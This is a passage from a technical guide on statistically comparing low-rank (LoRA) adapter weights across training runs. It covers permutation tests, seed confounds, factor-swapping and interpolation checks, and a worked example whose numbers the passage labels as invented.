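For weights, we compute the distance between every pair of runs and subtract the average distance within conditions from the average distance between them. To test this difference, we recompute it after reassigning the condition labels to the runs in every possible way. *Randomness of Shapes and Statistical Inference on Shapes* (2022) uses a test of this kind with Procrustes distances to compare groups of teeth. In *A new method for non-parametric multivariate analysis of variance*, Anderson (2001) developed a more general approach for ecological data, which rarely meet the normality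 assumptions of older tests.

A permutation test must shuffle labels across individual runs rather than across pairs of runs, because pairs that share a run are not independent. Pulici and colleagues follow this rule when they test whether adapters for similar documents have more similar subspaces. They found a correlation of only 0.12, but it was 4.4 standard deviations above what shuffled document labels gave.

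The number of seeds limits how small the p-value of a permutation test can be. With three runs per condition, there are only 10 ways to split the runs into two equal groups, so p cannot fall below 0.1. Four runs per condition give 35 splits and a minimum of 0.029, and five give 126 splits and a minimum of 0.008. For such coarse tests, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sensibly fixes in advance the smallest effect worth reporting and treats the p-value only as support.

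Whether runs share a seed matters as much as how many seeds are used. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen3-4B on mathematical solutions written by a stronger model. With the same seed, imitating all solutions and imitating only the correct ones gave updates with a cosine of 0.996. With different seeds, the same loss gave updates with cosines of 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. The main output directions still agreed at 0.99, but the input directions agreed at 0.07, which Nikolich and colleagues attribute to the random starting values of A.

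The 0.996 does not by itself show that the two losses have the same effect. To isolate the effect of the loss, we would compare runs with different losses and different seeds against runs with the same loss and different seeds. Low similarity despite a shared seed is more informative. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, had a cosine of about 0.06 with the imitation methods at the same seed. Its learning rate was ten times lower, but a tenfold change in learning rate alone gave a cosine of about 0.55, so the learning rate probably does not explain the whole difference.

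### Exchanging and interpolating factors

The weights can differ in ways that do not affect the model's behavior. A functional test measures the effect of the difference on held-out data, which was not used to train either run or to align their weights.

After alignment, the second run has factors B2' = B2R and A2' = R^T A2. We can build two hybrids, B1A2' and B2'A1, and put each in place of the original product. If the runs differed only by gauge, both hybrids equal the original. If each hybrid behaves like the run its B factor came from, the difference lies mainly in B, and likewise for A.

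We should compare each hybrid's predictions with those of both runs, because loss alone is not enough to tell whether a difference is real. In the re-paired example, both pairs have the same B, so the hybrids are the two original layers. Both could have a low loss even though they compute different functions.

A failed exchange can also be misleading. If the two A matrices started from different random values, they may read almost perpendicular input directions, and B1A2' will then fail even if both runs behave alike. In that case, exchanging the whole product BA in one layer is better because it needs no alignment. The resulting damage should be compared with the damage from the same exchange between two seeds of one condition, and with the damage from removing the update altogether.

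Exchanges should go in both directions because the results can differ. Sweeney moved sentiment adapters between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version without changing their coordinates. The adapter trained on the mathematics model raised the base model's accuracy from 0.549 to 0.844, but the adapter trained on the base model raised the mathematics model's accuracy only from 0.630 to 0.654.

Interpolation measures the loss at points between two runs' products, λW1 + (1 - λ)W2, for several values of λ. A barrier, where the loss rises above the straight line between its values at the two ends, is evidence that the runs are incompatible, but the absence of a barrier is weak evidence that they are the same. If the updates are small enough for the model's raw output scores to change linearly with them, the scores at λ are a weighted average of the two runs' scores. Cross-entropy, the usual loss,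 is a convex function of these scores, so there can be no barrier. Even two small adapters that had learned unrelated tasks would show none. Nikolich and colleagues found no barrier between two seeds, with a loss change of only 0.004 at the midpoint, but this is not enough to support their conclusion that the seeds had reached the same solution.

The loss must also suit both runs. Nikolich and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the bare final answer immediately after the question. DPO had a loss of 8.64, compared with 2.06 for plain imitation, yet it solved 93.5% of the GSM8K problems and plain imitation solved about 88%. DPO's loss is higher because it writes longer solutions before the answer. The three losses Nikolich and colleagues give between DPO and another method (3.82, 7.06 and 8.64) rise steadily to DPO's own value without a peak, although they report a sharp barrier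 there.

Comparing predictions directly is often more informative, with agreement between seeds of one method as the baseline. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares LoRA with a simpler adapter this way and finds that the two solve the same items about as consistently as one method does across seeds. Some of this agreement only reflects which items are hard. In *HALDETECT*, nine runs across three training-set sizes all missed the same 18 items, and runs with the same training-set size shared only slightly more errors than runs with different sizes. Agreement is therefore more useful when measured on items that only some runs get right.

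### Causes other than gauge or learned behaviour

Some residuals, and some apparent agreement, come from neither the gauge nor what the runs learned. Each cause leaves recognizable signs:

- Excess rank. The disagreement is in the weakest components. It mostly disappears when we truncate both products to fewer directions, and the truncated layers still give the same predictions.
- Directions the data never excite. The ordinary product distance is large, but the distance weighted by real inputs is close to zero. Predictions agree on data like the training data and may separate on other inputs.
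- Shared starting values. These inflate agreement instead of creating a residual. The row spaces match even for an adapter trained on an unrelated task from the same start, and the match disappears with a new seed.
- A poor optimum of the matching. Restarting the search changes the residual. Balanced Procrustes has an exact solution, so this concerns outer maps, CP factorizations and the averaging of several runs.
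- Different weights with nearly the same function. The products stay far apart after all the other checks, but predictions agree as well as those of two seeds from one condition.

Shared starting values can make factors misleadingly similar even after training has clearly changed them. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that different clients' A matrices were similar and that training had changed them. A common starting point could explain this, since matrices that each move a little from the same point remain close together. Ban and Ji supported this explanation by changing the seed. Sweeney's data suggest that a shared seed can also matter more than shared data. After 1,500 steps, direct matching was correct for 76.8% of coordinates between Qwen runs with the same seed and different datasets, but only 43.9% between runs with the same dataset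 and different seeds.

With three or more networks, one can also detect poor matching by applying the maps in a loop. Mapping run 1 to run 2, run 2 to run 3, and run 3 back to run 1 should return every coordinate to its original position. If it does not, at least one map is wrong. This check is useless when all the maps pass through one shared reference, because every coordinate then returns to its original position even if the matching is poor.

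Different weights can have the same function because an update contains redundant parts. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* tested three ways of removing part of LoRA's update. Each left a different remainder that kept more than half of the performance gain. Two runs could therefore rely on different parts and still give similar answers.

### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two rank-16 adapters, P and Q, change the same 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in a language model. P was trained on questions with and without tables, and Q only on the questions without tables. Did leaving out the questions with tables change what the layer learned?

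Each condition has three more runs. All eight runs start from the same A but train on their data in different orders. We also have an adapter trained from the same A on an unrelated task. Every product has four singular values of 1 and twelve of 0.1.

The raw factors of P and Q look unrelated, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.09 between same-numbered columns of B, but Q was saved in the SVD standard form and P as trained. As a positive control, we transform P with a random invertible matrix and compare the result with the original. After balancing and Procrustes alignment, the similarity is 1.00000, and a planted change of 5% is measured as 5%. The procedure works, so we can use it to compare P and Q.

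| Measure | P and Q | Different seeds, same data | P and the unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product cosine | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Similarity after joint Procrustes | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Mean squared row-space correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Product cosine, four strongest directions | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Product cosine, weighted by inputs | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

A product cosine of 0.71 means that gauge cannot fully explain the difference between P and Q. They are still far more similar than chance would predict, since the Procrustes similarity never exceeds 0.03 across 999 shuffles of both outer coordinate systems (p = 0.001). But this test exaggerates the agreement, because the row spaces match perfectly for every pair, including the unrelated task, and so that part of the similarity comes from the shared start. When we shuffle only the output coordinates, the similarity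 is still 0.50. P and Q also share something on the output side, but less than the first test suggested.

Seeds of the same condition do not match perfectly either. Their cosine rises from 0.94 to 0.97 when we keep only the four strongest directions, so the weak directions added by excess rank cause about half of the shortfall from 1. Between P and Q, the same truncation raises the cosine only from 0.71 to 0.73, so weak directions cannot explain most of the difference.

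The canonical correlations between the four strongest output directions of P and Q are 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 and 0, so one strong output direction has changed completely. The norms show the same pattern. After alignment, the Frobenius norm of the difference between P and Q is 2.14, only 1.3 times the 1.62 between two seeds. The spectral norm is 1.41, about three times the 0.45 between two seeds.

Inputs also vary twice as much along the changed direction's input vector as along those of the other three strong directions, so weighting by real inputs lowers the cosine from 0.71 to 0.41.

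We then test the condition labels. The 12 pairs within conditions have cosines from 0.93 to 0.95, and the 16 pairs between conditions have cosines from 0.69 to 0.73. Of the 35 ways to divide the eight runs into two groups of four, the true division gives the largest gap, so p = 1/35 = 0.029, the smallest value possible with this design.

The last step is to exchange the aligned factors and measure the loss on held-out questions.

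| Factors in the layer | Loss without tables | Loss with tables |
|---|---|---|
| B and A from P | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| B and A from Q | 1.21 | 1.75 |
| B from P, A from Q | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| B from Q, A from P | 1.21 | 1.75 |

The hybrids match the run that supplied B in both loss and individual predictions. Across the four seeds per condition, the loss on questions with tables ranges from 1.38 to 1.42 for runs like P and from 1.71 to 1.78 for runs like Q, so the gap between conditions is much larger than the variation between seeds.

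The difference is real. Leaving out the tables changed one strong output direction, and the layer now handles questions about tables worse. But all eight runs share one starting A, so an analyst would need to repeat the experiment from a different starting A before claiming that the same direction always changes.

If pairs from different conditions had also shown cosines of about 0.94 and the losses had agreed, P and Q would still have differed by more than a gauge transformation. But that difference would have been no larger than the usual difference between seeds, so the comparison would have given no evidence that the missing data mattered.

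### From results to a conclusion

In the table, "behaviour" means predictions and loss on held-out data, and "seed variation" means the differences between runs of one condition.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The positive control fails | Undecided. Fix the procedure first |
| Raw factors differ, but products agree up to rounding error | Gauge only |
| Products and behaviour both differ by clearly more than seed variation | Real difference in what the runs learned |
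| Products differ by more than seed variation, but behaviour does not | Real difference in the weights, with none found in behaviour. Test other kinds of input |
| Products differ, but by no more than seed variation, and behaviour agrees | Not gauge only. Undecided whether the condition has an effect, and more seeds may help |
| Products differ mainly in weak directions or in directions the data never excite, and behaviour agrees | Real difference in the weights, probably irrelevant for these inputs |
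| Similarity is near chance, starting values differ, and behaviour agrees | Undecided. Compare output directions and predictions, and repeat with a shared start |
| Similarity is high, but equally high for an unrelated task with the same start | Undecided. Repeat with different starting values |
| The residual changes when the matching restarts | Undecided. Improve the matching |
| Only one run exists per condition, and the products differ | Not gauge only. Undecided whether the condition or the seed is responsible |
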